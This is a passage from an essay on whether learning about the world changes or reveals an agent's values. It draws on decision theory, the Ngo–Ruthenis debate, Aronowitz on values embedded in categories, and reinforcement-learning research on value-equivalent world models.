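In one of their examples, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras. He expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. Local people start breeding cobras for the money, many of the snakes escape, and his utility is −5. His model can't explain an increase in snakes, so he adopts one that includes breeding and withdraws the bounty. This is how learning should work if the situation view is right. The governor's picture of the world changes, but each additional unit of snakes lowers his utility by 2 in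 both models.

Another example has three models that differ only in the equation for utility. In the first model, going right succeeds 75 per cent of the time and going left 50 per cent. The second reverses these figures. In the third, both directions succeed half the time. The third model is true, but the agent considers only the first two. If the agent keeps going right, it succeeds half the time, as the second model predicts, so it eventually switches to going left. It succeeds half the time there too, which favours the first model, so it switches back. Halpern and colleagues show that it will keep switching forever. An agent that treats its values as facts to be discovered may therefore never settle on any if the true model isn't among those it considers.

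These agents at least observe their utility after acting, which the keeper can't do for its pond. It might feel satisfied looking at a screen full of decoys, but it would feel the same about live fish, so the feeling can't show which of them it wanted. It may also never look for better evidence. Halpern and colleagues describe a tribe that performs a ritual every morning because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. Since the tribe never skips a day, it never observes anything that conflicts with its model.

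### Discovery or change?

The researchers Richard Ngo and Thane Ruthenis disagree about how often a better understanding of the world changes what someone values. Ngo is interested in value systematization, in which an agent replaces narrow values with simpler, more general ones that also cover situations the narrow values did not.

Ruthenis thinks many apparent changes in values are something else. For example, an agent with a perfect model of the world who loved two people, Alice and Bob, might work to improve the economy, but only for their sake. Ngo agrees about this agent. Ruthenis also argues that if someone's picture of a thing is accurate, learning about its parts or surroundings gives them no reason to value it differently. Someone who wants a certain gear to turn once a minute has no reason to change their mind when they learn what the machine is for or which atoms are in the gear.

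Ngo replies that even this value could change. The gear wears down, so the person has to decide what counts as the same gear. Relativity makes the length of a minute depend on the observer. Or the person may realise that they cared about whichever gear drives the piston, which is not the one they had in mind. Ruthenis considers the last case a simple mistake of fact. If you are about to send money to a friend and notice that the account number is a stranger's, you correct the number, but your goal of paying your friend stays the same.

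Ngo then changes the example so that the person is not mistaken. Their gear does drive the piston, but it repairs itself by constantly exchanging atoms with its surroundings, so there is no clear line between this gear and another. The person may therefore come to value "the gear that drives the piston", which is much easier to define, and be content with a replacement. Ruthenis says that this person has learned what they valued from the start. People can't inspect their own values directly, so they have to guess, and a new question can improve the guess.

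But if every change counts as a discovery, no observation could show that anyone's values had changed. The test for the decoys can help tell the two apart. If the person would have refused a replacement gear before thinking about atoms, and accepts one now, it is more natural to say their values changed. If they would have accepted one from the start, they made a discovery. If they would have had no answer, "discovery" seems the wrong word, and Ngo's account fits better.

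Ngo and Ruthenis also disagree about how strongly agents prefer simple values. Ngo thinks most agents do prefer them, and want their preferences to cover a wide range of cases. For example, someone with a rule against killing may think it right to divert a runaway trolley with a lever and wrong to push a person in front of it, yet see no moral difference between using a lever and using one's hands. Ruthenis would represent this person as adding up several utility functions, but Ngo objects that the answer then depends on exact numbers that the rules leave open. Ruthenis accepts that simplicity has some influence but doubts that it is strong, because the simplest values would be no values at all. For the keeper, simplicity would favour giving decoys either 0 or 10, since it could then treat them as equivalent to empty water or to live fish, but it wouldn't favour one of these values over the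 other.

### Values in the categories themselves

All of this assumes that the keeper's values are separate from its categories. Aronowitz argues that people's values are partly in their categories. Her main example is Masha, who grew up following Jewish religious law and is now an atheist. Masha no longer objects to mixing meat and dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks, "Should I have meat or dairy?" She may end up with a different meal than if she had asked whether she wanted something spicy. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still values aspects of her former religious life.

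She sets out the argument in terms of reinforcement learning. An agent in state S takes action A, receives a reward R and arrives in state S′. It keeps a Q-value for each pair of a state and an action, which estimates the total reward to come, with later rewards counting for less. A common method, Q-learning, updates the estimate like this:

new Q(S, A) = old Q(S, A) + α[R + γ max Q(S′, a) − old Q(S, A)].

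Here α sets how far the estimate moves, γ discounts future rewards, and the maximum is over the actions a available in S′. If α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, the old estimate is 4, the reward is 1 and the best Q-value in the next state is 10, the new estimate is 4 + 0.5 × (1 + 9 − 4) = 7.

A reward is a number that arrives at a certain time, but an agent has Q-values only for the states and actions it distinguishes, so Aronowitz asks how much of what an agent values depends on the reward alone. The world rarely determines which states an agent should distinguish. Someone planning tomorrow might frame the choice as working or relaxing, or as staying home or going out. Two people playing the same game of tic-tac-toe can be solving different problems, because an experienced player may consider only the board and the score of previous games, while a beginner also watches the opponent's face for a wince.

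Perhaps state spaces only reflect values that the agent has elsewhere. Aronowitz shows how this could work by defining the value of a representation as the expected utility of the best plan the agent can make with it, minus a penalty for using it. Suppose the keeper's two-state model leads to a plan worth 7 and has a penalty of 1, while the three-state model leads to a plan worth 9 and has a penalty of 2. The three-state model then has a net value of 7 and the two-state model 6, so the keeper should start distinguishing decoys. A designer could choose categories for robots in a hedge maze in the same way. A robot that trims the hedges needs to represent their height, one that finds its way out needs a floor plan, and one that clears obstacles from the paths needs to represent their weight. You could guess each robot's job from its categories, but only because the designer chose them to suit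 the job.

Aronowitz thinks this explanation fails for people. Psychologists have asked people to watch videos and press a key whenever a new event begins. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press the key when a moving figure changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs. Other boundaries, such as the one between indoors and outdoors, seem common to everyone, and some depend on what surprises a particular person. People's current rewards don't explain these patterns. It may even be reasonable for categories not to follow current rewards, since revising them all after every change of values would take a lot of effort, and the values might change back.

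Aronowitz argues that if categories neither come from current rewards nor simply reflect them, the best explanation is that they are part of what people value. She describes Hamza, who always wants to do what is best for birds. When he buys windows, he sorts them into single-glazed and double-glazed and chooses double, which is slightly safer for birds. He knows that a visible coating would protect birds much better, but doesn't think of it while planning. On the usual account, Hamza values birds and has planned badly. Aronowitz says that he is ambivalent, and that he could become consistent by changing either his categories or his explicit values. She also says that someone who picks up his brother's habit of noticing birds thereby gains some reason to care about them, though she isn't sure whether people will find this intuitive.

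But the evidence about event boundaries shows only that categories have causes other than current rewards, and those causes need not be values. For example, a French speaker can mark a change of direction without caring about such changes. Aronowitz also says she knows of no experiments on whether past values persist in people's present categories, as they are supposed to in Masha's case.

Someone who thinks that values are separate from categories can therefore accept that categories have their own history and influence choices, since tiredness also influences choices and nobody counts it as a value. To find out what Hamza values, we can remind him about coatings while he is still in the shop. If he changes his order, he cared about birds and had overlooked something. If he shrugs, he cares less about birds than he said. His values show in how he responds once he has both distinctions in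 mind, whichever one he started with.

Aronowitz answers this with an idea from the philosopher Jeffrey Seidman, that caring about someone partly consists in paying attention to them and their interests. A man who needs a reminder of his daughter's allergy before every meal does seem to care less than one who remembers it. This is convincing when the person could easily have paid attention, but less so for the keeper. It had no way to tell decoys from fish, so its failure to distinguish them is no evidence of what it cared about. Aronowitz also restricts her claim to agents with limited computing power, which leaves out ideal agents like Richard Jeffrey's.

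### Models trained to keep only what matters for value

Some artificial agents are designed to derive their categories from their values. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with limited capacity should not use it to predict details that make no difference to its plans. They call two models value equivalent for a given set of policies (rules for choosing actions) and value functions if the models always give the same expected reward plus discounted value of the next state. Suppose a keeper's reward comes from a camera that can't tell decoys from live fish. A model that predicts live fish where there will be decoys is then value equivalent to a perfect one. Adding more policies and value functions rules out more models, until only the perfect one is left.

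The game-playing program MuZero works on this principle. According to *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), its model learns only from rewards and from consistency with its policy, and can discard much of the detail in what the program observes. *VPFlow* (2026) treats two states as equivalent for a goal if the agent's value function gives them the same score. The model can then predict the wrong state as long as that state has the right score.

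This saves effort as long as the values stay the same. But if someone later persuades the keeper to care whether the fish are alive, and its model has merged live fish and decoys, the model has no variable for the new value to apply to. De Blanc's translation would not help, because it requires a new model that already makes the distinction. The keeper has to go back to the pond and learn more.

Keeping the old model also has drawbacks, even if the agent's goals stay the same. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent used a model to compare possible actions. Late in training, a model that had kept learning was right in 88 to 93 per cent of its most confident comparisons. A model frozen early on was right in only 53 to 64 per cent, because the agent's behaviour had changed and was leading it to states the model had not learned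 about. The result comes from a single pair of runs and concerns prediction accuracy more than the choice of categories.

Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, measured how much a model leaves out when it learns from value. In her artificial environment, four hidden variables determined everything relevant to the task, and the images also contained a more conspicuous but irrelevant pattern. She scored models by R², which is 1 if the four variables can be read perfectly from the model's internal state and about 0 if they can't be read at all. A model trained to predict a single value scored 0.10, and one trained to predict all four variables scored 0.765. As she increased the number of independent quantities a model had to predict from one to four, the number of variables it picked up also rose from one to four. Giving more weight to a single quantity did not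 have this effect.

A model that learns from value doesn't always lose so much. In another of Vakalis's environments, the four variables were plainly visible in every image, and models that also learned to reconstruct the images represented all four, whatever values they had to predict. So if the keeper's camera showed decoys clearly enough, the keeper's model might represent the difference before it mattered to the keeper. But learning to predict observations doesn't guarantee this either. In a third environment, a hidden quantity affected how observations changed over time, but tracking it would have improved the model's predictions by only about 0.3 per cent. None of the five models she tested learned it until she trained them to predict it directly. She describes this experiment as exploratory, and all her environments were artificial.

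An agent's values for several goals can together distinguish situations that its values for a single goal do not. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, give the example of a maze with a reward at one location. If each step multiplies the value by 0.9, every position three steps from the reward is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. An agent that knows only these values can tell that an action will bring it closer to the reward, but not which of several equally distant positions it will reach. A second reward elsewhere would usually give some of those positions different values. Letcher and colleagues prove that with enough varied goals, an agent's values are compatible with only one model of how the environment works.

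Letcher and colleagues also recovered such models from trained agents. One agent controlled a simulated arm with two joints and had learned to move its fingertip to four positions. The agent's values were only roughly accurate, but the model extracted from them was accurate enough to plan movements at a particular speed, which had never been one of the agent's goals. In a task with a car on a hill, they trained one agent to reach certain positions and another to reach certain speeds. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true environment.

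This is good evidence that agents with different values can share a representation of the world, and so that values and representations can be separate. But Letcher and colleagues gave their agents the state space, including the positions and speeds that mattered, so none of the agents had to discover, as the keeper did, that what it treated as one state was really two.
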